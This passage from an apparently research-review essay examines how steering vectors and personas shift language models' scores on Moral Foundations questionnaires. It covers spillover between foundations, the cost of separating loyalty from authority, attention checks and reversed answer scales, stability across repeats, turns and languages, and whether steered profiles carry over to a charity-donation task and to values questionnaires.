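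*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models on the Big Five personality traits, summarises spillover as the average absolute movement of the other traits per unit of movement in the target trait. The measure is 0 when only the target moves, and it is about 0.5 for the Norwegian pattern for loyalty.

The evidence from prompts is old and limited. In the search by Abdulhai and colleagues, every sentence that raised GPT-3's fairness score also raised its care score. That fails the strict standard but might meet the looser one, since care and fairness correlate at .61 in people. The search was also small, and most of the candidate sentences didn't mention the other foundations. A better test of what prompts can do would use personas that state an exception, such as someone who would do anything for their friends but has no special respect for bosses or officials.

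### A loyalty vector that moved everything

Andersen and Dichas report all five scores for Gemma 4 under each of their steering vectors. The table shows the changes from the model's unsteered scores, with the Norwegian pattern for comparison.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Push toward loyalty | −7.7 | −7.8 | +5.7 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
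| Push toward betrayal | −4.8 | −5.0 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Push toward care and fairness | −6.1 | −1.8 | +6.5 | +8.4 | +6.9 |
| Norwegians 5.7 points higher on loyalty | +1.9 | +1.4 | +5.7 | +3.7 | +4.0 |

The loyalty vector fails both standards. On average, the other four scores moved 1.3 times as far as loyalty did. Authority rose more than twice as much as the Norwegian pattern predicts, and care and fairness fell by nearly eight points, although the pattern predicts a slight rise.

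Pushing toward betrayal moved all five scores in the same direction as before, only less far. If the effect depended only on the direction of the push, every change would have reversed. The part of the effect that depends on direction is half the difference between the two runs' changes, and the part that doesn't is half their sum. The second part is larger, lowering care and fairness by more than six points each and raising the other three scores by between three and six. This flattens the profile, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 12.6 points to less than five in both runs.

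The part of the effect that depends on direction raises loyalty, authority and purity by 2.1 to 2.6 points each and lowers care and fairness by about 1.4. It seems to raise the binding foundations as a group rather than loyalty specifically. The vector for care and fairness even raised loyalty more than the loyalty vector did.

Andersen and Dichas conclude that the binding foundations can't be separated at this layer of Gemma 4. They may be right, but they can't establish this with a vector from one pair of sentences, probably applied much too strongly. Steering strong enough to flatten the profile could hide a selective effect that weaker steering would reveal.

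### Which foundations lie close together?

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence on how the foundations are arranged inside models. For each pair of foundations, they measured how far apart Reddit posts about the two fall along a direction meant to separate them. The distance is in standard deviations, and when both groups have the same spread, it equals the gap between their averages. For each pair, they report the largest distance among the layers where the two groups fall in the right order.

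| Relationship | What the theory predicts | Correlation among Norwegians | Result in 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | Close | .67 | Nearly coincide in all 14 (0.06 to 0.27) |
| Purity and the other binding foundations | Close | .64 and .65 | Purity stands apart in 12 |
| Fairness | Closer to care than to authority | .61 with care, .08 with authority | Closer to authority in 12 |

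In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distance is 0.07 between loyalty and authority and 0.82 between purity and authority. If the posts are roughly normally distributed, someone who knew only the positions of one loyalty post and one authority post along the direction could tell which was which about 52 per cent of the time. For a purity post and an authority post, they could do so about 72 per cent of the time.

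The theory's two clusters therefore don't appear in most of these models. Care and purity are each separate from the other foundations, while fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together. The exceptions are the two Qwen2.5-32B models, where fairness is closer to care, and the Qwen3-30B family, where purity is less isolated.

Yu and colleagues attribute the middle group to pressure toward compliance in pretraining and post-training. Loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all seven base models too, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. The subject matter may also contribute, since stories about judges, employers and the police often involve fairness, loyalty and authority together.

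Yu and colleagues acknowledge that none of this counts against the theory as an account of people. These distances show whether a model represents posts about two foundations similarly, whereas a correlation shows whether people who value one also value the other. Someone can care a lot about fair trials and very little about obedience, even if the same news stories involve both.

The distances weaken the paper's claim that models represent the foundations as separate directions. Much of its support comes from comparing posts about each foundation with non-moral posts. Five identical directions that only separated moral from non-moral posts would also pass that test. Comparing the foundations with each other is a stricter test, and loyalty and authority barely pass it.

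### The scores that nobody reported

To test whether a vector moves only its own foundation, one could steer with the loyalty vector and read all five questionnaire scores. Yu and colleagues report only the score that matches each vector. Their 68 successes out of 70 therefore show that the vectors raise their matching scores, but not whether they leave the other four unchanged. A vector that made every moral statement seem more important, or that made the model choose higher digits, would raise all five scores and still count as a success. Because each vector contrasts moral scenes with merely unconventional ones, the vectors quite likely share a general moral component.

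Hu and colleagues measured effects across foundations, but inside the model. They added each vice-to-virtue vector and used their ten-way classifier to see which virtues and vices became more probable. The care vector raised the probability of the care virtue by 0.113, and the purity vector raised that of the purity virtue by 0.313. These increases are unsurprising, because the vectors and the classifier come from the same kind of sentences.

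The effects on other foundations are more informative. The fairness and loyalty vectors both raised the probability of authority's virtue, which fits the middle group that Yu and colleagues found with different texts. Every vector also lowered the probability of purity's vice. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that all virtue involves distance from degradation, but the vectors may share a general goodness that would have the same effect. A shift in a classifier's reading also doesn't measure how many points a questionnaire score would move.

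### What it costs to separate two foundations

If each vector moves several scores, a researcher can try to cancel the unwanted effects with other vectors. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the strengths of the five vectors and $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ the resulting changes in the five scores. The entry $M_{ij}$ of the matrix $M$ is the change in score $i$ for one unit of vector $j$. If the effects are linear and add up,

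$$\Delta\mathbf{s}=M\mathbf{a}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbf{a}=M^{-1}\Delta\mathbf{s}.$$

With perfectly selective vectors, every entry off the diagonal would be zero and each score would have its own control. Large entries off the diagonal make the inverse expensive. In an invented case with only loyalty and authority, suppose that one unit of either vector raises its own score by 1 and the other score by 0.9. To raise loyalty by 1 and leave authority alone, the researcher needs

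$$\begin{pmatrix}a_L\\a_A\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}+5.3\\-4.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising both scores by 1 takes about 0.53 units of each vector, so moving a whole cluster takes much less steering than moving one foundation within it. Under the looser standard of selectivity, which lets authority rise by 0.67 in line with the human correlation, the pushes shrink to about +2.1 and −1.2.

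A steering ratio of 0.20 moved the matching score in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by an average of 0.28 points. If that ratio is one unit, moving loyalty by 0.28 points without moving authority would take ratios of about +1.05 and −0.95, roughly five times the range that Yu and colleagues treat as safe.

The two pushes partly cancel if the researcher adds them at the same layer. If the vectors overlap as much as their effects do, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), the combined push has a ratio of about 0.46. If the vectors are at right angles and their effects mix only in later layers, the ratio is about 1.4. Keeping the combined ratio at 0.20 would reduce the loyalty gain to about 0.12 points in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

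Small errors in the matrix also cause larger errors in the scores. If the true cross-effect were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the same pushes would raise loyalty by 1.24 and lower authority by 0.26.

The value of 0.9 is invented but plausible for this pair. In Gemma 4, the direction-dependent part of the loyalty vector's effect was slightly larger on authority than on loyalty. Other pairs may be much easier to separate. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness moved a correlated trait, carelessness, by only 18 per cent as much as nervousness itself. If the carelessness vector had the same proportional effect on nervousness, pushes of about +1.03 along the nervousness vector and −0.19 along the carelessness vector would move nervousness alone. Purity's isolation in 12 of the 14 models suggests that it may be the best candidate for selective steering.

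The calculation also assumes that a negative push undoes a positive one. Yu and colleagues found that small pushes in both directions had nearly linear effects, but the assumption failed completely for the loyalty vector in Gemma 4. Combined targets can also fail when the values are opposed. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) gave models two such values at once and found that one tended to dominate, as conformity did over hedonism.

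Measuring the matrix for moral foundations would take only 1,080 readings per model for five vectors, six non-zero strengths and the 36 items of the MFQ-2, plus 36 readings without steering. *Steering Geometry* (2026) sets out a much larger version for 20 values from Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle so that raising one should also raise its neighbours and lower its opposites. It also describes a problem with interpreting such a matrix: some vectors strongly affect every score, and some scores move easily under any vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, care moves far more easily than authority, so a loyalty vector might shift care more than authority for that reason alone.

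### Can better vectors avoid the problem?

One remedy is to make the vectors orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The researcher subtracts from the loyalty vector the part that points along the authority vector:

$$\mathbf{v}'_L=\mathbf{v}_L-(\mathbf{v}_L\cdot\mathbf{v}_A)\,\mathbf{v}_A$$

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a model's representation can change along one direction without changing along another only if the two are orthogonal. The loyalty vector can be made orthogonal to another foundation's vector by subtracting the component they share, but if their cosine similarity is 0.9, this leaves only 44 per cent of its length. Scaling the remainder back to its original length also amplifies any noise in it. This is equivalent to the matrix calculation and has the same drawback.

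In experiments on personality, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making all the trait vectors orthogonal reduced their overlap but also made steering substantially less effective. The researchers settled for separating only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. For moral foundations, that compromise would probably still subtract the overlap between loyalty and authority, where doing so weakens steering most.

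Orthogonal vectors can still have overlapping effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the vectors for traits such as autonomy, persistence and deference were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity of at most 0.086), but steering with one also changed the behaviours associated with others. The paper attributes this to different vectors leading the model into the same general pattern of behaviour. The angles between vectors therefore can't guarantee that each one changes only its target, so researchers have to check this in the model's answers.

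That result is also a reason to expect less from sparse features, since those vectors came from a sparse autoencoder and fewer than 1 per cent of its features accounted for half of each vector. Yu and colleagues again report only the matching score for their own sparse features. They chose the features closest to each foundation's vector, so if the loyalty and authority vectors are nearly the same, the two sets of features may overlap heavily. Removing the shared features before steering would be a simple test.

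Researchers could also build one vector for the whole target instead of combining five. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does this for combinations of personality functions, because earlier work disagreed about whether vectors for single traits can be added. For moral foundations, a researcher could contrast statements from speakers who are fiercely loyal to their friends and have ordinary respect for their bosses with statements from speakers who have ordinary loyalty and the same respect. The existing vignettes can't supply this contrast, because each one shows a single violation and doesn't show how the speaker regards the other four foundations.

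## Does a shifted score reflect anything stable in the model?

Steering can change a model's score without changing its moral outlook. The model may have begun to interpret the answer options differently, or stopped responding to the content of the items. Even a real change might disappear if someone reverses the answer scale, switches language or continues the conversation.

### Which models were answering the questions?

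Andersen and Dichas screened their six models with the questionnaire's two attention checks. A model passes if it answers 1 to 3 on whether skill at math is relevant to right and wrong, and 4 to 6 on the other item, which any attentive person should agree with. They used the digit probabilities to calculate each model's chance of passing both checks, and set the threshold at 92.2 per cent, the share of the Norwegian sample that passes. Picking digits at random would give a 25 per cent chance of passing.

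Gemma 4 and the two Qwen3 models passed the threshold, and the other three scored far below it. No model scored between 37.2 and 93.8 per cent in any run that presented one item at a time, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

The three failing models nevertheless had profiles close to the human average on every foundation. Their answers stayed near the middle of the scale regardless of the item, and the Norwegian averages are also fairly close to the middle. With 1 as the lowest answer, the three attentive models had squared distances ($d^2$) from the Norwegian average of 5.42, 8.98 and 11.59. A model that ignored the questions and spread its probability evenly over the six digits would have been closer than all three, with a squared distance of about 3.8.

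Two items are a weak test. A model that passes them can tell an irrelevant consideration from a truism, which is necessary for a meaningful profile but far from sufficient.

### The same questions with the scale reversed

Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed the check in both directions of the answer scale, but reversing it still roughly halved their distances from the Norwegian average. Those distances don't show how far the two profiles of one model are from each other, though the published midpoints make it possible to work that out. If $d_1^2$ and $d_2^2$ are the two distances and $D^2$ is the squared distance between the two profiles, then the average profile has

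$$d_{\text{mid}}^2=\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2}{2}-\frac{D^2}{4}.$$

For Gemma 4, the two distances are 5.42 and 2.80, which average 4.11, and the midpoint's distance is 3.65, so $D^2$ is about 1.8. Qwen3-14B gives nearly the same figure. The average squared distance between two randomly drawn Norwegians is 10. Comparing the square roots shows that changing only the numbering of the answers moves a model's profile a little over 40 per cent of the typical distance between two random Norwegians.

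Reversing the order of the answer options affects people much less than models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) cites survey research in which it had little or no effect on human answers. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models the MFQ-30 and two questionnaires on prejudice, and counted how many answers stayed the same after small changes. Consistency was acceptable when they reworded the items or replaced a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt. It dropped sharply when they reversed the order of the options, especially for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took the answers from the text the models wrote, so the Norwegian result probably wasn't caused by reading scores from probabilities.

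The results for reworded items support the questionnaire. The MFQ-30 has been online for years, so a model could have memorised typical answers to it. But new wordings wouldn't be in the training data, so memorised phrasing can't account for all of the consistency. Punctuation may matter more in other moral tests. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes GPT models whose choices in moral dilemmas were as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles.

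Andersen and Dichas also varied the word just before the answer. The order of the five foundations stayed similar across four versions, with agreement of .96 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and .76 for NorMistral-7B on a scale where 1 is perfect. But both models had failed the attention check, so the stable order may only reflect a consistent pattern in which digits the models choose. The totals and the values of $d^2$ changed with the wording.

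Averaging the forward and reversed profiles doesn't solve the problem either. If a model ignores the labels and gives the same digits both ways, a forward score of $s$ on a foundation becomes a converted reversed score of $42-s$, and the average is exactly 21. The more a model ignores the labels, the more averaging pulls its profile toward 21 on every foundation, which is close to the Norwegian averages for loyalty, authority and purity. The two models with published midpoints passed the check in both directions, so they can't be ignoring the labels altogether, but a smaller bias would still pull their profiles toward 21 to a lesser degree.

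### A persona that made a model pay attention

Qwen3-8B passed the attention check 99 per cent of the time with 1 as the lowest answer, but only about 30 per cent of the time with the scale reversed. The second rate is close to the 25 per cent expected from random answers, so the model seems to have answered almost at random on the reversed scale. Andersen and Dichas interpret the drop as a sign that the model follows the position of the digits and not the meaning of their labels. That can't be quite right, because a model that gave the same digits in both directions would pass almost every time on the forward scale and almost never on the reversed one.

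With the Norwegian persona in the prompt, the pass rate on the reversed scale rose to about 98 per cent. The persona therefore changed whether the model followed the questions as well as how it answered them. Any difference between the reversed scores with and without the persona mixes these two effects, and only the second concerns moral outlook. The forward scores are easier to compare because the model already followed the questions without the persona.

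The change may come from the persona's last sentence, which says that the respondent answers honestly and attentively and so amounts to an instruction to read carefully. A control prompt containing only that sentence would show whether it raises the pass rate without the Norwegian identity, and would be worth including in any study that steers with personas. Even with this instruction, the three failing models passed only 17 to 33 per cent of the time under the same persona, averaged over the two scale directions.

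### Closer to the Norwegians for the wrong reason

The steering vector toward betrayal brought Gemma 4 closer to the Norwegian average than any other vector Andersen and Dichas tried. The table shows the resulting scores next to those of an imaginary respondent who answers 4 to all thirty items.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, unsteered | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
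| Gemma 4, pushed toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| The answer 4 to every item | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | about 2.0 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Care and fairness moved closer to the Norwegian averages, but loyalty, authority and purity moved further away. The sum of the five gaps fell from 23.1 to 19.2 points, or by 17 per cent, while $d^2$ fell by 65 per cent. The percentages differ because $d^2$ gives less weight to deviations in which scores rise together as they do in people. If care and fairness had fallen and the other three scores had not changed, $d^2$ would have been about 1.8, so the unwanted rise in those three binding foundations barely affected it.

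The respondent who always answers 4 is more troubling. Its $d^2$ of about 2.0 puts it about as close to the target as Gemma 4 under the Norwegian persona (2.05) and closer than Qwen3-14B under the same persona (2.37). Those two models passed the attention check, which a constant answer of 4 would fail, so they weren't responding this way. But the distance alone doesn't distinguish a model that has taken on a Norwegian outlook from one that mildly agrees with everything. Researchers who steer toward a population should report the distance for a constant respondent, just as people who build classifiers report the accuracy of guessing. They should also publish all five scores, because a wrong profile is much easier to spot there than in a single number.

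### Is there a trait behind the answers?

Even an attentive model with consistent answers might have no moral traits for the questionnaire to measure. Psychologists treat a trait such as care as a latent variable, an unobserved cause they infer from how a person's answers to related items rise and fall together. If nothing in a model plays this role, its care score is only the average of its answers to six items.

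In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) tested this with two personality questionnaires. One covers six broad dimensions, including honesty-humility and extraversion, and the other covers dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models, now long superseded, and kept 365 from a representative British sample. They then used factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers varied together and check whether those groups matched the intended traits.

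In the human data, most items grouped roughly as the theory predicts. The models' answers did not:

- GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible.
- On the dark-trait questionnaire, the answers of the other two models had too little in common to justify looking for any factors at all.
- On the broad questionnaire, the leading factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where disagreement counts toward the trait. The models were apparently responding to how an item was worded more than to what it was about.

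GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty. But in its responses, cruelty was positively correlated with honesty and humility (.40), while in people the correlation is negative (−.33). This difference can't be seen in the average scores. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that traits inferred from such averages may be "cognitive phantoms", and Andersen and Dichas cite Qwen3-8B under the Norwegian persona as an example.

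*From Prompts to Constructs* notes that models may agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. On a personality test with reverse-scored items, these two answers partly cancel. The MFQ-30 and MFQ-2 count agreement toward every foundation, so a model that tends to agree gets high scores on all of them.

Peereboom and colleagues discuss a weak point in the critique. Their analysis treats a model as a population and each of the 401 responses as one of its members, but a model may be more like one person filling in the same form 401 times. Human traits describe differences between people, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern in one person's chance variations. Peereboom and colleagues answer that honesty and cruelty should still be opposed, but random variation around a fixed answer needn't match the ways people differ. They also studied personality in three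 models from one company, so their result is a reason for caution about moral foundation scores but doesn't show that those scores have the same problem.

Researchers can't simply repeat the analysis with the Norwegian pipeline, which gives the model each item separately. Simulated respondents drawn from the resulting probabilities showed almost no correlation between items. When Andersen and Dichas presented the whole questionnaire at once, the three Qwen models gave no usable answers.

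The best evidence against the critique comes from steering the models' internal activations. Yu and colleagues built their steering vectors from short scenes that contain no questionnaire items or answer digits. If the MFQ-2 measured only habits in choosing digits, we would not expect adding such a vector to raise the matching score, or subtracting it to lower the score. Yet scores rose and fell almost linearly with steering strength for nearly every model and foundation. The vectors also separated moral from non-moral Reddit posts, though weakly, even in base models that had not been trained to answer questions as an assistant.

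This is evidence that the answers have something to do with moral content, even allowing for Yu and colleagues' search for the best layer. But it mainly shows that models have moral concepts. A historian can understand a code of honour without being moved by it, and a model needs a concept of loyalty just to make sense of a novel. A trait would be a stable tendency to give loyalty a certain weight. Steering with the concept can change an answer whether or not the unsteered model has that tendency.

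A stricter test would measure the model without steering it. Researchers could record where its activations fall along the loyalty vector while it reads a set of dilemmas, then check whether that position predicts its loyalty score under many different prompts. If it did, the score would reflect something in the model that exists before anyone asks it about loyalty.

### Asking again, and asking as someone else

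Stability can also be measured without deciding what the score means. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) separated two kinds of variation that are lost in a single average. They had 15 models play each of 100 characters from an existing collection and answer the MFQ-30 on its original 0-to-5 scale, asking every question ten times per character.

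*Moral robustness* is about repetition. For character $p$ and question $q$, let $u_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of the ten answers. Robustness is one divided by the average of these values:

$$R=\frac{1}{\bar u}.$$

*Moral susceptibility* is about the characters. For each question, the researchers average the ten answers for each character and take the standard deviation of these averages across characters, $s_q$. Susceptibility is the mean over the thirty questions:

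$$S=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30}s_q.$$

(They calculate it within groups of characters and average the groups, which gives them an estimate of the error.)

If a model answers 4 nine times and 5 once, the standard deviation is 0.32. A model that did this on every question would have a robustness of about 3.2, roughly that of the least robust models. The table shows the range of results within each model family.

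| Family | Robustness $R$ | Average spread over ten repeats, in points | Susceptibility $S$, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 92.0–107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 10.0–27.7 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 9.8–14.5 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama 4 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

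Robustness differs by a factor of more than 30 between models, and model family accounts for 96 per cent of the variation. Size has no consistent effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is nearly three times as robust as the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Susceptibility varies much less and shows no family pattern, though larger models in a family tend to change slightly more with the character. GPT-4o scores 0.79 and GPT-4o Mini 0.66, but Grok 4 is less susceptible than its smaller Fast version. The two measures rose together in an earlier version of the paper, which used a slightly different set of models, but they are largely unrelated in the revised version.

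The last two columns matter most for steering. Even for DeepSeek V3, the least robust model, changing the persona moves an answer more than twice as far as repeating the question does, so persona effects are not sampling noise in any of the 15 models. Personas also moved the three binding foundations more than care and fairness. Going by the published values, average susceptibility is about 0.9 points for the binding foundations and about 0.6 for care and fairness. Care and fairness start near the top of the scale, at 4.1 and 4.4 without a persona, so part of the difference may be that they have less room to rise.

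The characters could also be fairly selective. One raised average loyalty from 2.5 to 4.7, while care stayed at 4.1, fairness rose by 0.3, authority by 0.6 and purity by 1.1. On average, the other four scores moved about a fifth as far as loyalty, which is less spillover than the human correlations would predict. This is one character out of 100, but it suggests that a full description of a person can separate loyalty from authority better than the vectors in the previous section did.

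The term "robustness" overstates what $R$ measures. The prompt is identical all ten times, so $R$ shows how repeatable an answer is, not whether the model would express the same view after an argument, a rewording or a reversed scale. A model that answered 3 to everything would have an infinite $R$. Making a model's sampling less random would also raise $R$ without changing its outlook.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust model, illustrates the problem. Without a persona, it averaged only 2.0 on care, compared with 4.1 across all models, and its other scores lay between 2.0 and 3.0. It seems unlikely that this model cares so much less about suffering than the other 14. It may have avoided taking a position when asked to answer as itself, and answered properly only when given a persona. If so, it would resemble Qwen3-8B, whose answers on the reversed scale made sense only with a persona.

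Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training determines robustness, because companies do it differently, and that pretraining determines susceptibility, because models learn from much the same text. Their explanation fits the pattern across model families, but they didn't compare base and instruct versions of the same model. Yu and colleagues did, and found that post-training greatly changed how far the vectors moved the scores. So for at least one method of steering, post-training affects how easily a profile shifts.

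### Unrelated text and other languages

Abdulhai and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-3 and PaLM, each time preceded by one of 50 randomly chosen book dialogues. Unlike a persona, these dialogues aren't supposed to change the answers. GPT-3's scores for fairness and loyalty barely changed from one dialogue to the next, while its scores for care and authority varied more. PaLM's scores were steadier overall. These are early models, but the design is still good because it gives a baseline for how much a profile drifts when nobody is trying to steer it. A steering effect smaller than that baseline wouldn't mean much.

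Changing the language is a bigger disturbance. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) compared multilingual and monolingual models. Moral scores differed between languages, and the differences only sometimes matched across the two kinds of model. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in Arabic, Farsi, English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese, French and Russian, and compared their answers with human ones. The profiles varied considerably by language. Some models adapted to the different settings, while others showed biases that Aksoy traces to the mix of languages in their training data.

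Whether variation between languages is a fault depends on the target. Human averages differ between populations, so a model meant to answer like a local person should change with the language, provided that it changes in the right direction. A company that wants its assistant to have one outlook needs the profile to stay the same across languages. If it tunes a persona or a vector on English questionnaires, it can't assume that Japanese users will get the same profile, and it would have to measure each language separately.

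### How long does a steered profile last?

All of these studies measure the profile at the start of a conversation. The few studies that follow a model's values over many turns disagree about what happens to those values.

*VALUEFLOW* reports a test in which researchers pushed benevolence strongly up in one run and strongly down in another, using a steering prompt only in the first turn of a 100-turn conversation. Both effects faded toward neutral over the conversation, the downward one slightly faster. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes a similar decline in unsteered models, which expressed a value strongly in the first turn and then moved toward a milder level, in line with the simulated user's leaning.

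In that study, how long the shift lasted depended on the steering method. In one condition, all four methods moved the model toward valuing power during the first three or four turns. Under one method, it had returned by the seventh turn to universalism, the value it favoured without steering. Under another, it kept favouring power throughout. Under contrastive activation addition, which steers with a vector averaged over many pairs of texts, it drifted back toward neutral. So adding a vector to the activations doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, even though the method doesn't rely on the model recalling an instruction.

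By contrast, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found little drift in personas with assigned values across repeated simulated conversations. The study compared each persona's position in the first two conversations with its position over the whole history. Under the strict criterion, only 1.9 per cent of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent with Gemma-4-E4B, the same model that Andersen and Dichas steered. The comparison may understate drift, because the whole history includes the first two conversations. Low drift also doesn't show that a persona matches its assigned values. Personas assigned a balance between survival and self-expression often came out as more survival-oriented, and as the title implies, such a mismatch can be present from the start and persist.

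The two sets of results may be compatible. The effect of a value set once at the start may weaken as other text accumulates, while a persona that returns with each new conversation starts without that text. None of these studies measured moral foundations, so how long a steered foundation profile lasts is unknown. Researchers could test this by giving a model a persona, letting it talk about something else for 0, 10, 50 or 100 turns, and then giving it the questionnaire with the response scale in both directions. An unsteered copy would need to have the same conversations, because its profile may drift too.

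## Does a steered profile carry over to other tasks?

People who steer a model's profile usually want to change what the model does, such as the advice it gives or the text it writes. A higher loyalty score on a questionnaire is of little use to them if the model otherwise behaves the same. One early experiment tested whether steering changes a model's behavior in a task involving money.

### What GPT-3 gave to charity

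Abdulhai and colleagues prompted GPT-3's DaVinci2 with either the sentence that had most raised its score on each foundation or one of their three political personas, then put it in a conversation with a fundraiser for Save the Children. The fundraiser's lines came from an existing collection of conversations about donating. If the model agreed to donate, the fundraiser gave it a choice of $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250. The researchers ran each prompt 20 times and averaged the donation amounts, weighted by their probabilities.

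| Prompt | Average donation | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | $144.87 | ± 6.35 |
| Purity | $112.45 | ± 14.91 |
| Fairness | $108.07 | ± 17.15 |
| Authority | $97.71 | ± 35.91 |
| Politically liberal | $95.86 | ± 7.61 |
| No prompt | $92.66 | ± 15.17 |
| Care | $88.09 | ± 34.64 |
| Politically moderate | $79.36 | ± 10.43 |
| Politically conservative | $23.93 | ± 50.81 |

As the paper highlights, the model gave 39 per cent less under the care prompt than under the loyalty prompt, but nearly all of that gap arose because the loyalty prompt made the model give more. With the care prompt, it gave only $4.57 less than with no prompt, well within the variation between runs. (The paper doesn't define the ± figures, which are probably standard deviations.) The experiment therefore provides no reason to think that a higher care score makes a model give less.

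The effects of the loyalty prompt and the conservative persona are much too large to be chance. Under the conservative persona, the model usually refused to give anything. In one published conversation, the fundraiser asks whether it is interested in protecting children's rights, and it replies that it isn't interested in donating. (The paper puts the refusals at 7 out of 10 runs, which is hard to square with 20 runs per prompt.)

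So a one-sentence prompt can change what a model does in a task that never mentions the questionnaire. Abdulhai and colleagues also treat the foundation scores as the link between the prompt and the donation, but their own results make that doubtful. The charity helps children in need, so a higher care score should raise donations if any foundation does, and it didn't. Conservatives tend to put more weight on loyalty and authority than liberals do, and the prompts for those foundations raised donations, yet the conservative persona cut them by three-quarters. The researchers call these results somewhat contradictory. They also cite a review that found American conservatives more charitable than liberals, and suggest that the persona gave so little because its profile didn't match a real conservative's closely enough.

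That might be right, but the wording of the prompts explains the results at least as well. The loyalty sentence is about sacrificing oneself for one's country, and a model that continues the story of a self-sacrificing person will naturally have that person give generously, even if the prompt hasn't changed the model's moral profile. The prompts also changed the conversation. Under the moderate persona, the model asked how much of its money would reach children, heard that 85 cents of every dollar would, and gave $100. Under the liberal persona, it offered $50 before the fundraiser had listed any amounts.

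With nine conditions and five scores, it is impossible to tell which score, if any, affected the donations. Abdulhai and colleagues already had questionnaire scores for about 25 candidate sentences, so they could have run the donation task with all of them and checked whether the scores predicted the amounts. An even better test would use pairs of prompts that are worded very differently but produce the same profile. If the profile determines the donation, both prompts in a pair should lead to similar amounts.

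The researchers also use the experiment to address the concern that GPT-3 had memorised questionnaire answers from its training data. The experiment doesn't settle that question either, because a model that had memorised every answer would still respond to a sentence about self-sacrifice.

### From one questionnaire to another

Activation steering avoids the problem of suggestive wording because the prompt stays the same. Yu and colleagues used it to test whether a moral vector also changes answers to questionnaires outside Moral Foundations Theory. They built a new vector for each of their 14 models by subtracting the average activation for authority scenes from the average for care scenes.

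The first outside questionnaire was a 21-item version of Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which scores ten basic values. The second was a single question that asks respondents to place themselves on a scale from very liberal (1) to very conservative (7). The researchers chose the layer by its effect on the MFQ-2 and kept it for both tests, so their search for the best layer can't have inflated these results, though it may have inflated the slopes on the MFQ-2.

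| Score | Predicted change when pushed toward care | Models that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Up | 11 of 14 |
| Benevolence | Up | 11 of 14 |
| Self-transcendence (the average of universalism and benevolence) | Up | 10 of 14 |
| Tradition | Down | 11 of 14 |
| Conformity | Down | 10 of 14 |
| Conservation (a cluster that includes tradition and conformity) | Down | 11 of 14 |
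| Political self-placement | Down, toward liberal | 4 of 14 |

For the six Schwartz scores, the direction was right in 64 of 84 cases, or 76 per cent. These cases are far from independent, because two of the six scores are averages that include the others, and the scoring subtracts each respondent's overall average, so a rise in some values forces a fall in others. A model's six scores therefore tended to be right or wrong together. Eight models had all six right, while the base version of Mistral-7B had all six wrong. Ten of the 14 models had more than half of their scores right. If each model had an even chance of doing so, ten or more would succeed about 9 per cent of the time.

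Yu and colleagues reply that the failures are mostly in models whose MFQ-2 scores were also hard to steer. If the vector didn't affect a model's moral answers, we wouldn't expect it to shift that model's values either. This pattern makes real transfer more likely than it would seem from the raw count alone.

The shifts are small, though, and the table shows only their direction. At the largest steering ratio, 0.20, conformity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falls by about 0.24 points on a 1-to-6 scale, and universalism rises by 0.07. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct counts as a success on universalism with a rise of less than 0.01.

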